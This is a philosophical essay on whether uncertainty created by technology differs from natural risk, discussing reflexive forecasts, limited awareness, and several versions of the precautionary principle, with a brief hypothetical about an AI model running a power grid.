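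Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that people who build complex enough systems won't be able to predict what those systems do. Society can't study such technologies from the outside either, because its predictions affect how they develop. Research sometimes leaves decision-makers less certain than before. Each future discovery or catastrophe is also a singular event, so there is no series of similar events from which to calculate the odds. They conclude that this uncertainty, which they call "a monster from the standpoint of classic distinctions", is objective and so more than a gap in somebody's knowledge, but is also unlike the randomness of dice.

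### Builders who can't predict what they build

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann compared computers with living organisms and asked how well anyone could describe very complicated ones. He suspected that the simplest way to describe what a complicated enough object does is to describe how it is built, whereas it is easier to say what a clock does than to describe its gears. His example was the brain's ability to notice visual analogies. Anyone can define a triangle in a few words, but there may be no way to define every visual resemblance people notice without describing the brain itself.

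Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that future engineers will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. People would then lose control of what they make "by design" rather than by mistake.

Trautteur (1972), in *Prediction, Complexity and Randomness*, put von Neumann's conjecture into mathematical terms and found that it is false in that form. In his version, one machine predicts another if it produces the same output in fewer steps. The conjecture then means that no simpler machine can predict a machine above a certain level of complexity. But adding parts that do nothing makes a simple machine more complex without making it harder to predict. Trautteur showed that there is no upper limit on the complexity of machines that something simpler can predict, or of those that nothing simpler can. A system's complexity alone therefore doesn't show that its builders will be unable to predict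 it. He also suggested that a well-understood object might become this hard to predict when it breaks, which would explain why faults are so difficult to diagnose.

Even where the conjecture holds, it concerns only a complete description, and safety engineers often need to know much less. The shortest way to describe a million random digits is usually to write them all out, but anyone who knows how the list was generated can be sure that it contains no letters. Similarly, it may be possible to guarantee that a machine will never do one particular thing, even if nobody can predict the rest of its behavior.

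Von Neumann's example, the brain, is also a product of evolution. According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, he expected that builders would one day feel as helpless before their machines as people do before complex natural phenomena. If he was right, complex machines are more like nature than simple machines are, which seems to count against treating uncertainty about them as a separate kind.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

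If people widely believe a forecast that a technology will cause a disaster, their government may ban the technology, making the forecast wrong. An earthquake forecast has no such effect on the fault. Dupuy and Grinbaum treat society as part of the system it is trying to predict, much as pedestrians were part of the system that made the Millennium Bridge sway. They cite Breuer's theorem, which implies that an observer inside such a system cannot have full information about its state.

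Nobody has full information about a fault or a dam either, so the theorem doesn't by itself establish a new kind of uncertainty. It is harder to see how any public forecast could be correct if people react to it. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that one often can be, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their conditions. Let P be the public forecast and R(P) the result after people have reacted to it. A correct forecast is one for which:

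R(P) = P

At least one such forecast exists if the possible values lie within fixed limits and R is continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump).

Suppose a chemical plant has a 10% chance of an accident this year if nobody expects one. Each percentage point in the public forecast leads to precautions that reduce the chance by four points, down to a minimum of zero. A forecast of 10% would be wrong because the precautions would remove the danger, and a forecast of zero would be wrong because nobody would take any. A forecast of 2% would be correct, since it would lower the chance by eight points, to 2%.

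To find this number, the forecaster has to know how people will react. If they only half believe the forecast, so that each point lowers the chance by two points instead of four, the correct figure is about 3.3%. Palacio-Vera considers this a stringent requirement and warns that forecasters may never find the correct forecast, even if one exists.

Safety rules can easily break the condition of continuity. Suppose the plant has a 10% chance of an accident if it runs, and the regulator will close it if the forecast is 1% or more. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 1% or more makes an accident impossible, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 10%. Economists have also found cases with no correct forecast in more realistic settings. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintains that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version, but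 Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies there may be no statistically correct forecast unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

The forecaster at the chemical plant can avoid the problem by giving separate figures of 10% if the plant stays open and zero if it closes. Both figures remain correct whatever the regulator does.

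Sometimes more than one forecast can be correct. If depositors expect a run on their bank, they will withdraw their money and cause one, but if they expect calm, most will leave it there. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, "hermits". In a group of trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast even if no correct private forecast was possible, because the announcement determines what people do.

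Dupuy and Grinbaum also look for a self-consistent forecast. They want people to picture a catastrophe that is frightening and credible enough to make them prevent it. Since the catastrophe won't happen if people succeed, Dupuy and Grinbaum propose treating it as inevitable but giving it a "vanishing, but non-zero weight", which they insist isn't a probability. Their example is Sir John Stevens, then head of London's police, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't.

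It isn't clear what this weight adds to a probability. The 2% forecast for the chemical plant has the same effect. It is low because people take it seriously, and it would stop being true if they ignored it.

### Warnings, thresholds and one-off events

Dupuy and Grinbaum think that if uncertainty were simply a lack of knowledge, learning could not conceivably increase it. But under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, learning can increase uncertainty. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a system is safe, then sees a warning that is nine times as likely to appear if the system is unsafe. The warning divides the odds of safety, which were 9 to 1, by nine. The chance that the system is safe falls to 50%, leaving the person with no idea whether it is safe.

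Under the same rule, though, nobody can expect to become less certain on average. If the warning has a 90% chance of appearing when the system is unsafe and a 10% chance when it is safe, this person should expect to see it 18% of the time. The other 82% of the time, no warning will appear, and their confidence that the system is safe will rise to about 99%.

Tipping points are another reason Dupuy and Grinbaum give for doubting that probability applies. A system can behave predictably for centuries and then change abruptly once it passes a threshold. They argue that cost-benefit analysis is trivial far from the threshold and meaningless close to it. But people who don't know where a threshold is can still assign probabilities to its position. Suppose the fish in a lake will die out once pollution reaches some threshold between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. If the fish have survived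 a level of 60, the threshold must be between 60 and 100, so raising pollution to 70 has a 1 in 4 chance of killing them. It may be wrong to treat every level as equally likely, but that would be an ordinary factual mistake about how pollution affects the fish.

The claim about singular events is more important. If a probability is just a frequency, an event that can happen only once has no probability. Leonard Savage instead treated probabilities as degrees of belief that show up in a person's choices. Suppose someone has no preference between a bet that wins a prize if a new technology causes a disaster by 2050 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning the same prize. That person is treating the disaster as having a 1% chance, which makes sense even if it can happen only once. Dupuy and Grinbaum accept that Savage's theory removes Knight's distinction between measurable risk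 and unmeasurable uncertainty, but they don't think the theory fits the new threats.

Every event is singular if we describe it in enough detail. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 happened once, and seismologists can learn from it only because they consider other earthquakes similar enough to it. Engineers have the same difficulty with buildings. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that the meaning of a structure's failure probability is still disputed after more than 50 years of use. The probability could be the frequency of failure among similar structures, someone's degree of belief, or a nominal figure that holds only for a particular model and set of observations. Singularity therefore doesn't distinguish self-generated uncertainty from the uncertainty engineers already face with many dams.

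One drawback of Savage's approach is that his rules require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not with anyone else's. One expert can put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10 million without either breaking a rule. Earthquake data will gradually bring two seismologists' estimates closer together, but experts on a new technology may have no comparable evidence before they have to decide. Their numbers are then much less useful, but this is a difference of degree because it depends on how much evidence there is.

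Dupuy and Grinbaum add that people don't think as Savage's theory requires. They describe a choice that the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. Urn A contains ten red balls and ten black ones. Urn B contains 20 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn, bets on a colour and draws a ball. On Savage's theory, urn B is never the worse choice. Someone who suspects it contains more red balls can bet on red, and someone with no suspicion has an even chance, as with urn A. Yet when Ellsberg asked a group of leading economists, he found evidence that people prefer urn A.

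Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude from this that people who have no information about a singular event won't make up a probability for it, and will usually do nothing if allowed to. This may help explain why governments wait for a catastrophe before they act. But this is a claim about psychology, and people's dislike of guessing doesn't show that a guess would be meaningless. Dupuy and Grinbaum also call the preference for urn A irrational.

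### Possibilities that nobody listed

All these answers assume that people know what the possibilities are. Dupuy and Grinbaum make a stronger point when they write that research can uncover hidden complexities and show that people's mastery was partly an illusion. Their point is stronger because research may uncover possibilities nobody had thought of.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson call this predicament "limited awareness". One of their examples simplifies a decision Australians made in the 1920s to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist might consider only whether the moth will eat the cactus or ignore it, and never think that it might eat native plants instead. The real moth got rid of the cactus, but some other animals that Australians introduced to control pests had worse results.

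Bayes' rule covers only how to redistribute confidence among possibilities already on the list, so it can't help a conservationist who hasn't thought of native plants. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, write that in the standard theory the universe of possibilities shrinks as people learn, because evidence can rule possibilities out but can't add any. Evidence also can't raise a probability that starts at zero. When the French tried to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever, but it didn't occur to them that the water was helping the fever spread.

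Karni and Vierø propose making room for a new possibility by reducing confidence in the old ones proportionally. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate this rule with someone guessing what a cinema is showing. The person thinks there is a 60% chance of a thriller and a 40% chance of a comedy, then realises that the film could be a drama. If drama gets 20%, thriller falls to 48% and comedy to 32%, so a thriller is still one and a half times as likely as a comedy.

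That seems sensible for films, but Steele and Stefánsson show that it can't be a general rule. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't thought of. This makes an affair seem less likely compared with friendship, because it gives an innocent explanation for what he saw. He has changed the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities without being irrational.

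Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for how much of one's old beliefs to keep after discovering a new possibility. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, also finds that rationality constrains people much less here. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks philosophers need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before they need a rule for spreading confidence over the new list. Two people who start with the same probabilities and see the same evidence must end up with the same probabilities under Bayes' rule, but they may reasonably disagree after discovering a new possibility.

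People who suspect that they have missed something can add "something else" to their list of possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson apply this to solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose a government thinks geoengineering would be 10 units better than doing nothing in every case it has considered, and sets aside a 10% chance for cases it hasn't. The known cases contribute 90% of 10, or 9 units, to the expected benefit. The government should therefore refuse if it expects geoengineering to be more than 90 units worse than doing nothing, on average, in the unknown cases.

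The government can base these figures on experience. For example, early industrialists had no idea that their factories might change the climate, and a policymaker may judge that the unforeseen effects of big technological changes have usually been bad. Steele and Stefánsson also consider the principle that people should include foreseeable changes of mind in their present beliefs. Under this principle, someone who gives "something else" a probability of 20%, but expects to raise it once they learn what it is, should raise it now. Karni and Vierø (2014) showed how expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, can represent beliefs about discovering unknown consequences.

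Steele and Stefánsson see allowing for unspecified possibilities as fairly close to ordinary reasoning. A cyclist who allows for "some unusual road incident" on the way to work hasn't listed every collision or swooping magpie. They think such vague possibilities differ from more specific ones in degree.

Setting aside some probability for unknown possibilities works better for deciding whether to go ahead with something than for making it safe. The French doctors could have set aside 5% for unknown causes of yellow fever and still left the bowls under the beds, because nobody can design a test for a danger they can't describe. And as Dupuy and Grinbaum point out, people don't always know that they don't know something, and then they won't set anything aside. Uncertainty about which possibilities to consider does seem to differ in kind from uncertainty about which of them is true.

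Nature, like technology, can pose risks that people haven't conceived of. In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, Europeans knew that sex could spread disease, but before Columbus's voyages they couldn't have included syphilis among the risks. Natural risks are easier to bound only because humanity's long survival limits how dangerous steady natural causes can be, even those nobody has identified, while a new technology has no such record.

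### When the label depends on the model

The older division between chance (aleatory uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) may not be a difference in kind either. As Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen use the terms, aleatory uncertainty becomes epistemic as soon as the modeller sees a way to reduce it, for instance with a better instrument. Chabridon (2020) summarises their view in lecture slides, saying that the label depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

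In his lecture, von Neumann gave the example of a computer that can hold only ten digits, so it has to discard half the digits in the 20-digit product of two ten-digit numbers. The arithmetic completely determines the resulting error. But these errors vary so irregularly that engineers can usually treat them as random, much as a gambler would treat a digit of π that no one has computed.

Li and colleagues hold that the two labels mean fundamentally different things. But they accept that even their example of chance, the wind on a building, involves ignorance, because engineers model the wind from past measurements.

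A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, tests whether the label on an uncertainty matters by changing it and checking whether decision-makers would learn anything different. Sometimes they clearly would. Suppose 100 bridges each have a 1% chance of collapsing this year. If the 1% reflects local gusts that strike each bridge independently, we should expect about one collapse, and there is practically no chance of losing all the bridges. If it reflects doubt about a design that all the bridges share, there is a 99% chance that none will collapse and a 1% chance that they all will. The average number of collapses is the same, but a transport minister would want to know about the shared design, so choosing the wrong label can be a real mistake.

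Whether uncertainty counts as self-generated is also partly a modelling choice. Who made something is a historical fact, but whether its danger depends on people's reactions can vary with what the assessor includes in the system. A market crash is as external as an earthquake for a small investor, who can't affect it, but internal for a regulator responsible for the whole market. The choice can still be wrong. An engineer who treated footsteps on the Millennium Bridge as an outside force would be mistaken, because the bridge's sway changed how people walked. Humphreys also defines opacity relative to an observer.

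### Does it matter who made it?

Most human-made dangers are also new, or hard to understand, or sensitive to how people react. To find out whether origin matters in itself, we need cases that separate it from these other features:

| Case | Did people make it? | Can experts explain what it does from its parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | No | Only partly |
| Clock | Yes | Yes |
| New variety of potato | Partly, by choosing which plants to cross | Only partly |
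| Virus that evolved in bats | No | Only partly |
| Identical virus from a laboratory | Yes | Only partly |

People can make something without understanding how it works. Von Neumann thought people understood living things much less well than machines because living things were so much more complicated. That was a fair comparison in 1948, but an AI model has more in common with a potato than with a clock. Developers don't choose a model's weights, just as a breeder who selects potatoes for size or taste doesn't choose their chemistry. The breeder may end up with a variety that contains too much of the plant's natural poison.

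Two viruses with identical genes but different origins will spread equally fast among the same people and respond to the same drugs, so a doctor treating a patient has no reason to ask which one the patient has.

Someone who doesn't yet know what a virus can do should ask where it came from, because its origin is evidence. For example, an attacker may have designed it to resist existing drugs, while a virus from bats has probably never been exposed to them. Once a laboratory has tested those drugs on the virus, its origin is no longer useful for judging whether they work. Origin may still help to predict whether there will be another outbreak, since a laboratory might have more of the virus in a freezer and an attacker might try again. These are reasons to expect a different record or different reactions, both of which the comparison was meant to hold equal.

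Solar geoengineering also has a natural counterpart in large volcanic eruptions, which put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and partly inspired the proposal. If an eruption and a fleet of aircraft released the same particles in the same places for the same length of time, the climate would respond in the same way. Steele and Stefánsson expect unpleasant surprises from geoengineering because nobody has tried it on anything like the necessary scale, but a natural event on that scale would be just as unfamiliar.

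If the record, the feedback and the opacity are equal, origin therefore seems to make no difference to how likely the harm is. It can still affect what people can do about the harm, since a government can ban geoengineering but not volcanic eruptions. Baum observes that this contrast is imperfect, because people may be able to deflect an asteroid, and can reduce the harm from many natural disasters by building shelters or making power and food supplies more resilient.

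The origin of uncertainty matters more when people decide who is responsible. Dupuy and Grinbaum illustrate this with what philosophers call moral luck. A drunk man drives home in the rain, brakes too late for a red light and skids over a pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he only gets a fright. If he kills a child, the courts and nearly everyone else will judge him far more harshly, although he drove the same way.

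A bet, unlike the driver's choice, is judged by the odds when it was made. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, it is right to bet on black, even if a white ball comes out. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that a society developing a dangerous technology is in the driver's position, because future generations will judge its choice by what the technology turns out to do. That is a good reason to take the choice seriously, but it doesn't make the uncertainty any different, since the driver was equally likely to find a child on the crossing in both versions of the story.

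People can be responsible for harm from a risk they didn't create. A government that ignored a good forecast of an eruption, for example, would share the blame for the deaths. But the makers of a technology usually have more choices than people who live near a volcano. They can use a simpler design that they understand better, test it for longer or decide not to build it. If they release something they can't explain, they have chosen to impose that uncertainty on other people, and it seems fair to expect them to do most of the work of reducing it.

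## The precautionary principle and the origin of a risk

A dangerous technology can spread before anyone has proved that it causes harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require people to act before such proof exists. Some of these rules cover all serious threats, including natural ones, while others cover only human activities.

### Three formulations

A precautionary rule has a harm condition (how bad the possible damage must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be) and a remedy. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this combination by its existing name, the "tripod", and argues that people should adjust its parts to each case. One of his sample rules bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another applies only if there is some scientific evidence of such harm, and requires people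 to switch to an alternative only if that is feasible.

The best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't assign the burden of proof or limit where the threats come from. The declaration does set such a limit in a nearby principle, which restricts environmental impact assessments to "proposed activities". Principle 15 could therefore cover an insect pest that arrives on the wind as well as a chemical plant.

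Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped to convene the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). This version applies when "an activity" threatens health or the environment, even if the harm is not serious or irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The participants complained that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

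The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) applies to a "phenomenon, product or process", which is broad enough to include natural dangers. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and evaluate the science. If they find reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine how large the risk is, their options range from doing nothing or funding research to imposing a ban.

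| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection |
| Knowledge condition | Full certainty is not needed | Cause and effect need not be fully established | Reasonable grounds for concern, but an inconclusive evaluation |
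| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after looking at all alternatives | Proportionate measures, from research to a ban |
| Only human activities? | No | Yes | No |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the proponent | Decided case by case |

The last two rows are connected because a rule that shifts the burden of proof can only apply to things people choose to do. An earthquake, for example, has no proponent who could be asked to prove that it is safe.

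Shifting the burden of proof doesn't have to mean demanding certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes it as requiring proponents of an activity to show, up to some threshold, that it is safe, instead of requiring opponents to show that it is harmful. Europe already does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies can't sell until they have done the scientific work. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that the European Commission refused to make this a general rule, and that most experts agree the precautionary principle doesn't by itself require a reversed burden of proof.

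The strongest argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it gives companies a reason to look for dangers in their products. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to investigate. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, says a major benefit of the strong principle is that firms must research the risks of what they make. This argument treats human-made risks differently from natural ones without assuming that the uncertainty about them is special. It relies instead on the company having the product, the records and the money for tests, when nobody is in a similar position with a natural hazard such as a volcano.

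### The objection that it forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects to the strong version of the principle, under which speculative evidence of a danger to people or the environment is enough to require regulation, even if it is expensive. He accepts weak versions such as Rio's, which he calls truisms. He still considers them useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans surveyed had agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

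Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, and that this is a worse defect than the usual complaint that it would be ruinously expensive. When the American government considered cutting the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the change was expected to cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and about 112 lives annually. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug private wells with even more arsenic in them. The stricter limit, like the existing one, might therefore poison people.

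Many of his other cases work the same way. Banning nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown but probably means burning more coal. Long trials of a new medicine protect patients from its side effects but leave others without a treatment that might have saved them.

The Wingspread wording refers to activities, and a disease isn't an activity. A regulator could therefore reach a definite answer by counting the side effects of a medicine and ignoring the deaths from the disease it treats. Sunstein suspects that much of the principle's appeal comes from this kind of omission. He argues that people tend to believe that nature is "essentially benign" and so assume that danger comes mostly from human intervention. They also mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, which makes the side effects of a new drug more vivid than the cure.

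The principle's wording does not really exclude harms caused by regulation, since a government that bans something is also acting. Steel makes this point against philosophers who defend the principle by saying that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. If regulating is an action, the harm it causes falls under the weightier duty, and the argument counts against the regulations it was meant to support.

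### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's principle is narrower. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is absurd if applied everywhere. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and another yields 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin requires the first option because its worst outcome is 6 and the other's is 5. If the first scenario has a 99% chance of happening, the option maximin requires yields an average of 6.99, while the other yields 14.9.

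Gardiner therefore allows maximin only when four conditions hold, which he adapted from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable idea of the probabilities. They must care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable. Those outcomes must also be realistic, which rules out applying maximin to far-fetched threats.

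Under these conditions, the principle doesn't apply to many of Sunstein's cases. If a ban on nuclear power could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, for example, the ban doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. Gardiner thinks the principle fits climate change, and that people who disagree about precaution there are really disagreeing about whether the conditions are met. The conditions don't include where a danger comes from, so the principle could apply to an asteroid if there were a cheap and reliable defence, and might not apply to a risky factory.

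Steel finds the result close to trivial because nearly every sensible rule recommends a precaution that has almost no drawbacks and is certain to prevent a catastrophe. The easy case therefore gives little guidance for harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects on different grounds, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single core does.

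I would add that the second condition does most of the work, and it's the one that new technologies are least likely to meet.

Developers and patients care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine, so they wouldn't be content with a guaranteed minimum. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says AI may be a case where nobody can assign probabilities, but still warns against simply eliminating the worst case.

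### Steel's consistency test

Steel keeps the precautionary principle general but restricts it with two requirements, consistency and efficiency, which together make up his account of proportionality. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the first requirement.

A rule that bans anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe contradicts itself. It bans nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, but it also forbids that ban because burning more coal instead might make climate change catastrophic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel's remedy is to fix the level of safety people want and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence at which the rule no longer contradicts itself. Regulators can also choose a different precaution. Requiring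 a second cooling system has fewer side effects than closing the reactor, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

A further rule, which Steel calls the meta-precautionary principle, is that uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against serious threats. It stops regulators from demanding so much evidence that they never act.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but it has an awkward consequence for new technologies. Raising the standard of evidence removes the least documented dangers first, and those are often the dangers of the newest technology. Suppose that banning a new machine would mean burning more coal. Scientists have studied coal smoke for generations, so the evidence against coal is much stronger, and a regulator who follows Steel might have to drop the ban even if the machine is worse. It is then sensible to look for a precaution with few side effects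 of its own, such as a small trial. Applying efficiency and consistency together leads to roughly the same choice.

Dupuy and Grinbaum doubt that anyone can apply proportionality. They discuss a French law of 1995 that called for "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage, and ask by what coefficient the measures should be proportionate if nobody knows what the damage would be. The question is fair when people know nothing about the harm, but regulators usually know something. For example, they may not know the probability of a poisonous gas leak but still know roughly how many people live downwind.

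### When nobody knows that the rule applies

Dupuy and Grinbaum argue for a third kind of uncertainty, and they also raise a problem with the precautionary principle's knowledge condition. The principle applies when people lack certainty, so it assumes they know they lack it. But people can be unaware that there is anything they don't know, and then they can't tell whether the condition is met. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that the principle, applied to itself, "will invalidate itself before our eyes".

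No precautionary rule would have led the French doctors in Panama to remove their bowls of water, because the doctors didn't suspect the bowls. The European Commission's version of the principle is especially prone to this problem, because officials can't invoke it until they have identified a possible harmful effect. Wingspread's reversed burden of proof helps only a little, because a manufacturer who has to show that a product is safe will test it only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

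A defender of the precautionary principle could extend it to possible dangers that nobody has noticed. This would lead back to the paralysis Sunstein describes, because anything, including the precautions themselves, might carry such a danger.

The objection doesn't seem to invalidate the precautionary principle, because a rule triggered by identified threats can still be useful against those threats. But the objection does show that the rule needs supplementing with practices that don't depend on a trigger, such as introducing a technology gradually and keeping a way to withdraw it.

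### Arguments from mere possibility

If a merely conceivable danger were enough to stop a project, nobody could do anything, but some merely conceivable dangers do deserve attention. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) looked for a way to identify which ones do. He was writing about nanotechnology, whose critics feared self-replicating machines and whose enthusiasts promised to revive frozen corpses. He noticed that each side saw clearly how uncertain the other's predictions were.

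Hansson calls an argument a mere possibility argument if it draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action *can* lead to some result. Such arguments can be good. For example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded.

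Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Not acting could do the same, so this possibility gives no reason to choose one course over another, and Hansson would leave it out. He also worries that people consider only the possibilities someone happens to have mentioned, or only those that suit their existing views.

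In his test of alternative effects, Hansson considers whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is just as plausible and at least as important. Insect-sized flying robots might be used as weapons, which seems a reason not to develop them. They might also be used to gather intelligence, and if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight, the robots could prevent a war. Hansson doesn't claim that this settles the matter. Someone could reply that terrorists would use the robots too, and someone else could reply that the robots would be used to find the terrorists. When the two effects are equally plausible and equally important, they only cancel each other out.

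Under the test of alternative causes, an objection to an action fails if something as bad could happen just as plausibly without it. One objection to nanotechnology was that it would create a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without. Hansson thinks this objection fails because any useful new technology might create such a divide, including whichever ones received the money instead. He applies the same test to hoped-for benefits. The hope of cheap desalination is no argument for funding nanotechnology in particular unless someone can outline how nanotechnology would provide it, because biotechnology might do so first.

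Someone might argue that no electricity company should let a particular AI model run a power grid, because the model could have a hidden defect that makes it black out a city.

The test of alternative effects applies here because the model could also prevent a blackout by noticing a failing transformer that human operators would have missed. If that is at least as plausible, and preventing one blackout matters as much as avoiding another, the claim gives no reason to reject the model.

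The city could lose power without the model, which matters for the test of alternative causes. The present control software may contain hidden defects, as Ariane 5's guidance software did. Operators make mistakes, and a solar storm could damage the network whoever is running it. Natural causes count the same as human ones in this test, because it concerns only whether keeping the model out would make a blackout less of a possibility.

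So the claim fails both tests as it stands, but a narrower one does better. Suppose that the country's electricity companies now use a mixture of systems, and all of them want to install the same model. A single defect in that model could then black out every city at once. The present mixture is much less likely to fail that way, and it is hard to think of an equally large benefit that depends on every company choosing the same model. The solar storm could still cause a national blackout, but sharing a model would add a second risk without making a storm any less likely. The narrower claim also supports a narrower remedy, which is to let companies use the model provided that they don't all depend on it and that each keeps an independent way to take over.

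Evidence could change either result. If tests showed that the model cut off the supply in 1 of 50 simulated emergencies, the argument would no longer rest on mere possibility, and Hansson's first test is meant to be set aside when there is real information about what is likely.

### Novelty, spread and complexity

Some possibilities survive both tests. *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (Hansson, 2011) offers three further criteria for deciding which of them are serious. These are novelty, effects with no limit in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem. Applying these criteria is the fourth step of a five-step procedure. People first collect possibilities that point in different directions, then ask scientists to specify or refute them, then apply the two tests. After judging how serious the remaining possibilities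 are, they look for a decision that they could still defend however things turn out.

Self-generated uncertainty probably meets these criteria more often than uncertainty about natural events. Every technology is new at first, whereas most natural hazards are older than humanity. People can ship a product to every continent within a year, and a chemical that nothing in nature breaks down may stay in the environment for centuries.

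The match between self-generated uncertainty and the precautionary criteria is far from complete. The uncertainty about the Millennium Bridge was self-generated, but the danger was confined to one bridge and ended when it closed. A new model of toaster is novel but meets neither of the other criteria. A virus that jumps from bats to people can meet all the criteria, even though nobody made it. A large volcanic eruption changes the climate of the whole planet, but it is not novel.

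An AI model's score depends on how its developer releases it. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off, which puts some limit on how widely and how long a defect can do harm. If the company publishes the weights, they can't be recalled, because anyone can copy them. The uncertainty about what the model might do is the same in both cases, since the weights are the same. Interference with complex systems depends on whether people connect the model to a power grid or a stock market, or only use it to check spelling.

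These criteria therefore explain much of why people worry more about new technologies than about nature, without relying on the origin of a risk. They also identify the exceptions, which a rule restricted to human activities would get wrong.

### The same harm with a different cause

People seem to care about a risk's origin even when nothing else differs. In *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) ran four experiments that kept the harm constant and changed its cause. In one comparison, people judged the deaths of the same number of birds more negatively when humans had caused them than when nature had. In another, people read identical information about a risk, but some were told it came from nuclear power and others from solar power. They judged nuclear power more harshly. The feelings the situation aroused statistically accounted for the difference in how people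 evaluated the harm.

Siegrist and Sütterlin regard this as a bias that can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an agency can afford to save either 1,000 seabirds from oil or 1,500 similar birds from a natural disease. If it follows a public that minds deaths from oil twice as much, it will save the 1,000 seabirds, and 500 more birds will die than if it had chosen the disease.

Alternatively, people may have been answering a slightly different question. An oil spill, unlike a storm, suggests that somebody was careless, that the same company may do it again and that a fine might prevent it. Someone who calls the spill worse may be including the wrongdoing in the judgement, which would be reasonable when deciding whom to fine.

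Carelessness in causing a spill isn't a good reason to treat each dead bird as a greater loss. It bears on who should pay and how to prevent the next spill, and officials can consider both of those separately. They would count the carelessness twice if they also gave each bird more weight.

The comparison of nuclear and solar power is harder to explain by responsibility, because people build both. But people already felt differently about the two technologies. This suggests that some of the preference for natural hazards may be a preference for whatever arouses less dread, and Sunstein's account of a supposedly benign nature also supports this. To separate the two explanations, a better test would describe a spill that nobody could have prevented and a flood that officials had ignored warnings about. If people judge the flood more harshly, they are responding to responsibility. If they still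 judge the spill more harshly, its human origin matters to them for some other reason.

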